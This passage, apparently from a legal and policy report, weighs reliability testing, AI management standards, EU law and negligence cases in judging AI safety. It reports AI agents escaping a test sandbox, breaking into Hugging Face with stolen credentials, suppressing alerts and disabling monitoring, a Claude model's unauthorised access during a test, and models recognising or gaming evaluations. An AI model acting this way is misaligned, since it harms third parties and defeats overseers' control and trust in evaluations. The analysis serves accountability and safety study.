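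It takes much less testing to show that a system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for. A standard that required a fairly short independent test could have kept that system off the road, even though passing the same test would prove little about how often a system causes deaths.

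### Starting with some confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Assessors usually know more, such as how engineers checked the emergency braking. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets a demanding goal, for example that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this statement. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above the acceptable rate *p*, where a test has most trouble detecting it. If systems that meet the goal almost never fail, the confidence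 after *n* clean miles or hours is roughly

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million clean miles, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. For the robot and its limit of one in a million, the figures are about 750,000 hours and a little over 5 million hours.

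So a standard could let good engineering evidence replace much of the testing. For the force limiter, 90% might be easy to defend, because assessors can read its code. That figure is harder to justify for the assistance policy. The maker might cite its development method's unbroken record of success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no initial opinion, after seeing a method succeed *n* times out of *n*, should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it would take eight successes to reach 90%. Each would have to be a similar product that people had used long enough to know its failure rate, and very few robot makers have eight such products.

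### An update restarts the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done on the same version of the software. Even a repair counts as a change because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad repair could reduce reliability by any amount.

A robot maker that sends out new weights every month would therefore struggle to support the one-in-a-million claim. Its 10,000 robots work about 300,000 hours a month, so before each update arrives, the maker can show at best that the current version's rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours.

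The maker could argue that some of the old evidence carries over. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its 69 million clean miles and then gets an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor started with strong confidence in the old version but has only a weaker belief about the new one.

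Evidence also loses value when the software stays the same but the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and is now used in summer, when difficult conditions are less common. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

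Waymo's published figures combine data from many software versions. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety, which is their purpose, and Waymo relies on separate checks before each release. But someone suing over a crash that happened last week would want to know about the version in that car.

### When a pass does not carry over

The zero-failure bound assumes that the system fails as often in use as it did in the test. But the failure rate can change when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the arm lets go once in 10 million hours on hard floors and once in 100,000 hours on rugs. If rugs make up 1% of the test, the average is 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours, well within the limit. In homes where people stand on rugs 30% of the time, the same model weights produce about 3 per million hours, which is three times the limit, even though every figure in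 the test report is true.

Rare cases also tend to cause a large share of the harm, but a test of ordinary use consists mostly of ordinary rises and may count a bruised knee the same as a fall down the stairs. Rare cases can also be numerous. Suppose 1,000 unusual situations each make the arm let go once in 100 million hours. Together they cause 10 failures per million hours. A test of 3 million hours would find about 30, nearly all of them different, and fixing all 30 would lower the failure rate by only about 3%. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

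Some recent AI models can also recognise that someone is testing them. This is unlikely to be a problem for the assistance policy, which responds only to estimates of posture and force, but it could matter for a home robot controlled by a large language model. Researchers had already found in 2025 that leading language models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models from each of the three big American developers did better than older ones.

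Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But it also describes a model that Hua and colleagues trained to act differently when it recognised a test, and an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model it was assessing seemed to know it was being tested.

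If a model does behave better in tests than in real use, more testing will not help, because it only adds confidence about how the model behaves when tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt.

### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

Simulation is the obvious way to get more hours of testing. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with about 20 million driven on real roads. A robot maker could simulate 3 million hours of rises without putting anyone at risk.

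But the maker also has to show that the simulator is accurate, and the zero-failure bound applies to that test too. Suppose the maker repeats 200 simulated slips with volunteers in safety harnesses, and the outcome matches every time. The simulator could still be wrong about as many as 1.5% of slips. If the maker claims that the arm lets go in fewer than 1 slip in 2,000, or 0.05%, that possible error is 30 times the claimed rate. Volunteers in harnesses also may not fall the way frail 85-year-olds do. Simulation is probably most useful for finding failures, which engineers can then reproduce with the real robot.

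Another approach is to release the product in stages. If the first robots have worked for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the bound on the rate is 3/*T*. In a next stage lasting *k* times as many hours, the maker should expect no more than about 3*k* failures:

$$\frac{3}{T}\times kT = 3k.$$

A deployment stage ten times as long as everything before it could bring 30 failures, while one that only doubles the total could bring 3. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more careful version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues, who tie each stage to a conservative forecast of safe operation. Early customers carry more of the risk, so the maker should tell them this, and might begin in care homes where staff can help.

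Monitoring then has to continue after release. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries, but they need to be recorded in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that a safety monitor failed, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The robot's log should therefore record holding on too long separately from letting go too early.

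### What a standard could reasonably require

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 already recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to make measured reliability an explicit objective because measuring it is not practical for every product. A company that could measure reliability but only follows the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

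Demanding 3 million hours of home use before a robot goes on sale would be unreasonable, because only robots already in homes can accumulate those hours. A standard for standing-assistance robots could instead require something like 6,000 staged slips before release, covering different floors, footwear and body weights in realistic proportions. If the arm held every time, that would show a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 slips. The maker would then expand sales in limited steps and publish the failure rate from actual use.

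The standard should also require the maker to report every test run, including the failures. Suppose the maker trains 20 policies, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The maker could then sell that policy with a genuine certificate of 95% confidence. This would be harder if an independent laboratory chose the slips and kept them secret from the training team, particularly if the maker had to pay for new slips after each failure.

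After an update, the maker should either repeat the tests or explain in writing why the earlier results still apply. For models that might recognise a test, Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable the test is alongside its results. That seems a sensible minimum, but readers would still not know how to correct the results.

### The passed test in court

If the woman's robot had passed its 2,000 test slips, her fall would not prove the test report false. With a slip every 500 hours, the 10,000 robots would meet about 7,300 slips a year, and a failure rate just under 1 in 670 would result in about 11 falls. A judge could fairly infer from a clean run that the policy was not grossly unreliable on slips of the kind tested, but would need evidence on whether those included a slipper on a rug.

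The arithmetic could also help her show causation. If the maker kept the weights, her expert could run them through many more slips and estimate how often the arm lets go. Suppose it lets go in 1 slip in 1,000. A policy that bad had about a 14% chance of passing the original 2,000 trials, but another 4,000 would have had a 98% chance of catching it. She could then argue that a proper test would very probably have stopped the maker from releasing those weights. If the arm lets go in 1 slip in 50,000, the extra trials would have had only about an 8% chance of revealing the problem, and she would need a different argument.

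## Whether a management process shows care in building general-purpose AI

A laboratory can test the standing-assistance robot by staging slips because the robot has only one job. A large language model might suggest recipes, repair databases and comfort lonely teenagers, and the company that trained it does not know in advance what users will ask for. A standards committee therefore could not list every hazard of such a model, let alone set a pass mark for each.

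Standards bodies have mostly responded by writing rules for developers rather than for models. The robot maker had a force test as well as a management-system certificate, and it could have staged more slips. A developer of general-purpose models may have little to show a court except its process.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security.

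A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and separately assess how the company's AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The company must audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and reporting concerns, and the company must justify leaving any out.

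To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body usually checks the documents first and then whether people follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. An auditor might ask to see the impact assessment for a chatbot, find out who approved it, and follow up one of the risks it lists. The auditor would not normally test the chatbot, and the standard sets no limit on how often it may give dangerous advice.

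The certificate also covers only the activities the company chose to include. A developer could certify how it manages its commercial chat service and leave out the research environment where it tests unreleased models. A claimant's lawyer should therefore read the scope statement first.

### Four functions and no pass mark

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and does not certify anyone against it. The framework divides risk management into four functions, shown here for an invented companion chatbot.

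| Function | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names a manager who can block a release |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm | Discovers that many users are under 18 |
| Measure | Chooses tests and tracks the risks | Counts bad replies to users in distress |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, acts on them and decides whether to proceed | Delays the release until the replies improve |

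NIST breaks these functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One is that the organisation has determined and documented how much risk it will tolerate, but NIST does not prescribe the amount. IEC 61508 also leaves that choice open, but engineers using it then convert the choice into a required failure probability. NIST's framework has no equivalent of a SIL.

### Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

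Several leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Typically, the company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. It tests new models for these capabilities and describes the safeguards it will apply if a model crosses a capability threshold.

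The thresholds make these frameworks more specific than NIST's. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise its framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over one such revision. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that a second, weaker framework had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

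He may be right about how to run a company in a fast-moving field. But a measure that the defendant can loosen is not much use to a court as a general test of care. The court can still ask whether the company followed the version in force when the harm occurred.

### Why a documented process might be care

Negligence law concerns conduct, which includes running a risk management process. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a jury has to learn what the developer foresaw, which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. A dated risk assessment is better evidence of this than an executive's recollections three years later. It also helps to counter hindsight bias by showing jurors how the danger looked before anyone got hurt.

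Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, develop this argument for the most advanced models. They argue that ordinary negligence law could give NIST's framework legal weight without a new statute. They note that aviation software developers must document their work and trace it through the whole software life cycle so that regulators can audit it, and they think this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. For nuclear power, they cite research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough governance records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

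These comparisons are weaker than they look. An aviation auditor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. Decker and Rauhut's finding concerns what courts and insurers reward, which may differ from what prevents accidents. The legal argument also relies on *The T.J. Hooper*, which a court could just as easily use against a developer that had fully followed NIST's framework.

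Kierans and colleagues recognise that paperwork can hide danger. They cite a study by Juraku and Sugawara of Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, with serious safety problems persisting while formal procedures continued. To prevent this in AI, they propose six additions to NIST's framework. The most useful in court would be a record of each decision to trade safety against something else, with the reasons. It would show the jury how the developer assessed *B*, *P* and *L*, and an expert could say whether that assessment was sensible at the time.

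### Choi's objection

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024) that NIST's software frameworks set no standard a court could apply. The frameworks are flexible by design and let each organisation decide how far to take them, so even a careless company can truthfully claim to follow them. Choi was responding to proposals to protect software companies from liability if they followed secure development practices like those NIST recommends.

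Suppose two companies sell companion chatbots, and each chatbot has 10 million conversations a year with users in distress. The first company decides to tolerate one harmful reply per million of these conversations, and delays release until tests support that figure. The second decides to tolerate one per thousand, records the decision and releases its chatbot at once. If both meet their targets exactly, the first chatbot gives 10 harmful replies a year and the second gives 10,000. Both companies have governed, mapped, measured and managed their risks, as NIST's framework recommends. A judge might well think the second company careless, but would have to base that judgment on something other than the framework.

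Juries routinely apply "reasonable care", which is just as flexible as the framework, as its defenders can point out. But the jury then sets the standard itself, using the framework only as headings for the argument. Those headings still have some value. If a company never asked whether children were using its chatbot, it failed to carry out the Map function, however that function is interpreted, and an expert can tell the jury so.

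Choi's objection is weaker against ISO/IEC 42001 because a company can fail to meet the standard, for instance by skipping its internal audits. But the company still sets its own risk criteria, so the second chatbot maker could probably get a certificate.

### Do certified companies cause less harm?

If certified companies reliably hurt fewer people, courts would have a reason to give certificates weight, whatever the theoretical arguments. The best evidence on this comes from older management standards and is mixed.

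David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. A later study by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, and found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. This suggests that a process works better when it is aimed at the harm in question. But both studies counted injuries to employees, not to the people who used the companies' products.

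A company can also hold a quality certificate while making a very bad product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while an outside body certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand.

The British government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate for information security make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are probably more likely to apply for the certificate, so some of that difference would exist without the certificate. Cyber Essentials requires five kinds of technical control, including firewalls and prompt security updates, which makes it quite unlike a management standard. It is much harder to find good evidence that ISO/IEC 27001, the management standard for information security, prevents breaches.

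Nobody seems to have published a study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework reduces harm, and individual cases prove little either way. For example, Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, a year later, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. An outside partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. A better process might have caught this mistake, but nobody knows how many others the existing process caught.

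### METR reviews a risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed documents from any developer's safety process, so they are a good test of how far such documents can support a safety claim. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company expected under its own policy. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

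Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. The report supports the second claim with experience of earlier models, an examination of the training process and the results of an alignment assessment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

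METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment of these claims in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

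The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

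This makes it harder to treat a thorough process as proof of care. A standing-assistance robot whose arm is too weak to hurt anyone would have an excellent injury record, but a court could learn nothing from that record about the maker's safety process, and the maker could not rely on it when selling a stronger arm. Similarly, Anthropic's conclusion about its July models may be correct and still give little support to a claim about later models.

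The review also shows how documentation helps reviewers assess a developer's argument. Because Anthropic had divided its argument into separate claims, METR could accept the conclusion and reject much of the support for it. Reviewers would have much less to examine if a developer simply announced that its models were safe.

Reviewers also need access to the evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR saw extensive private data this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that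 the information could help other developers move faster. A claimant could ask a court to order disclosure, usually under confidentiality rules, but only after filing a lawsuit.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests in its policy, but researchers do not yet know whether those tests measure the danger.

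### When a company breaks its own rules

A company's written process can be used as evidence against it. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), lawyers for a customer who had slipped on a puddle in the garden area of an Indiana store relied on the company's safety manual. The trial judge told jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show the degree of care Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. Jurors could consider the manual, but a company may ask its staff to do more than the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage that.

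Under this approach, a developer that broke a policy promise to monitor its test agents continuously would not automatically be negligent, but it would have a lot to explain. The policy suggests that the developer knew of the danger and thought monitoring was practical, which is much of what a claimant needs to show about *P* and *B*. The developer also cannot object, as it might with an ISO standard, that the rule was written for somebody else.

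Published promises also create legal risks. Misleading customers about safety can violate consumer protection law even if nobody is injured. A company that takes on a protective task can also be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or people relied on the company to do the task. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking, and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit in San Francisco, includes it alongside claims for negligence and product liability. California's frontier AI act goes further and requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

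All of this gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague policies. A policy requiring "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to breach than one stating that "an engineer reviews every unexpected internet connection within an hour", although the specific policy is far more useful to engineers. Indiana's rule reduces that incentive a little. A minimum level of detail set by someone outside the company would probably reduce it more.

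### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the service encouraged emotional dependence and lacked proper safeguards for children.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Because this was an early ruling, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties reported that they had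 agreed to settle, as did other families with similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided what a careful developer would have done.

Existing standards would have helped Garcia's lawyers only up to a point. ISO/IEC 42001 was about two months old when her son died. A company following it should have recognised teenagers as users and considered what long, intimate conversations might do to them, but could then have chosen its own response. NIST's later guidance on generative AI mentions emotional entanglement with chatbots, but came out five months after his death. The closest match was probably IEEE 2089, a 2021 standard for digital services that children are likely to use. Its provisions that providers should recognise child users and take their needs into account throughout design would have been a good basis for cross-examination, but it is still mainly a process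 standard.

None of these documents contained a simple rule for what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide, such as leave the role-play and give the details of a crisis line. An independent tester could check that rule by sending the chatbot 1,000 such messages and counting the failures. The rule was also feasible, since Character.AI introduced a similar pop-up in 2024. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for such conversations. Without such a rule, Garcia would have needed experts to persuade the jury that a careful company would have thought of it unprompted. Even then, she would have had to prove that following it would probably have saved her son.

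### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The tests used AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had never confirmed that the sandbox was sealed.

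The agents found a software flaw and used it to escape. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and they broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI made the connection. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. An August investigation by METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

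California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its internal policies, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

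The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. It did not plead negligence. Neither of its claims requires it to prove a particular victim's losses. If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, it might have struggled to recover purely financial losses, because California courts often refuse to impose a duty to prevent them.

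The complaint alleges that OpenAI's published assurances about sandboxes and monitoring misled the public. If the company did break its own policies, those policies are evidence against it even without an ISO or NIST standard. The fines might be small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, 80 incidents counted as one violation each would cost $400,000. A court could count many more violations, and the state also wants any profits from the unlawful practices and an order making OpenAI change how it works.

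*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, all during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But leaky sandboxes at every other lab would not excuse OpenAI's under Hand's reasoning about the tugs.

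OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that better monitoring is impractical. In August, the company asked California to amend the state's AI law to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Fortune, 2026).

The standards that best fit this accident were written for ordinary computer networks. ISO/IEC 27001 lists controls for separating networks, keeping test systems apart from live ones and monitoring for unusual activity. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes blocking all network traffic except traffic specifically allowed. An assessor can check this rule by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Because these agents could find previously unknown flaws, a careful developer might have gone further and physically disconnected the test machines.

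Monitoring needs similar protection. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Security engineers have long tried to stop employees from editing the logs of their own actions, and the same precaution makes sense for agents. With a working alarm and someone to respond, OpenAI could have stopped the attack well before the end of the second day.

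These controls would have limited the damage without changing what the agents were trying to do. They are enough for a hacking test, which can run on a disconnected machine. But a customer who uses an agent to book flights or repair a website has to give it access to the internet, and no existing standard sets out how to show that the agent will stay within its instructions there.

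## What happens when European law gives standards a fixed effect

In the cases so far, a judge or jury chose how much weight to give a standard. The EU instead fixes the legal effect of some standards in advance, through the presumption of conformity. This is close to what supporters of a compliance defence want, but it only helps a company sell its product. Different rules determine who pays when the product injures someone, and conformity counts for much less under them.

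### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the Act does not specify the level. Article 40 relies on standards to supply the detail, in five steps:

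1. The Act sets a requirement, such as the one on accuracy.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for it. The European Commission's 2025 request covers Articles 9 to 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity.
3. A committee drafts the standard, and national standards bodies comment on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
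5. Authorities then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the requirement, as far as the standard covers it.

A published standard gives no presumption until the fourth step. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes that step as a review of substance, so the Commission can refuse a standard it considers too weak.

Following a cited standard remains voluntary. A company can meet the requirement in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and *Article 41* gives these the same presumption.

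An authority can act against a dangerous product that meets a cited standard, but it has to show what is wrong with the product. The Commission therefore slightly overstated the effect of cited standards when it wrote, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers relying on them are "automatically deemed compliant".

### One standard cited, 17 months late

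The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, adopted the first one, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In early December, EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited.

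The other standards are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were still drafts in July.

The two bodies had already tried to speed up standards development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft could skip its final vote if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, went well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. But if the Commission cites such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, even though the committee has not yet fixed its known faults.

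EN 18286 also covers less than an engineer might hope. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system standard for AI providers in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company works, not how often its product makes a dangerous mistake. But the Commission's AI Office indicated in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, as Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so a certificate for it brings no presumption of conformity.

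EN 18286 is the first standard to complete all five steps, but it is unclear how much of a presumption it brings. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The general rule, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended *Article 40*, gives high-risk systems a presumption only for Section 2. A paragraph that legislators added in July 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, so they probably assumed that EN 18286 would have the usual effect. A court could well agree, but the wording leaves room for argument.

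### Late standards and later deadlines

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the main reasons. For systems that the AI Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

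Legislators could have kept the old dates, since the Act lets companies prove compliance without a standard. They evidently thought too many companies would struggle to do that. So a slow standards committee can in practice delay a law even if the law doesn't formally depend on its work.

The amendments also clarify that a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, unless it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from correcting faults in learned systems. Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software misreads some applicants' CVs. Retraining would correct the fault, but if an authority regards the new weights as a significant change, the company must then meet every high-risk requirement.

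### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The standing-assistance robot is a machine, and under the same amendments the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, meeting a cited AI Act standard will also give a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

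The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises machine makers. The regulation replaces the directive under which EN ISO 13482 gained its presumption of conformity.

Most manufacturers will still assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the job. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in.

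For some other risky machines, a manufacturer can avoid an outside check by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A machine with a self-evolving safety function needs the outside check even if the manufacturer follows such standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) gives several possible grounds for this stricter treatment, including a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both apply to neural networks.

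The Machinery Regulation also sets specific rules for self-evolving machines. The machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These are sensible precautions, but the first would not have helped the woman, because the arm let go while doing its defined task in its defined movement space.

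The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance firm, asks whether the term covers only machines that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common kind whose weights the maker fixes beforehand. The wording favours the first reading. For instance, the clause on risk assessment refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. But the reason for requiring an outside assessment applies to fixed weights too, because assessors have trouble predicting what either kind of machine will do.

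Under the AI Act, a component of a product can be high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes fixed weights, the robot's policy probably doesn't need assessment by a notified body. In that case, it isn't high-risk, and the AI requirements due in 2028 won't apply to it.

The maker could also try to avoid the outside assessment by arguing that the assistance policy exists to help people stand, not to protect them. Only self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions need that assessment, and the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure. The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly, including anything whose failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The assistance policy clearly fits that definition, but this matters little if the Machinery Regulation doesn't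 require a notified body to assess the robot.

### What signing the code of practice achieves

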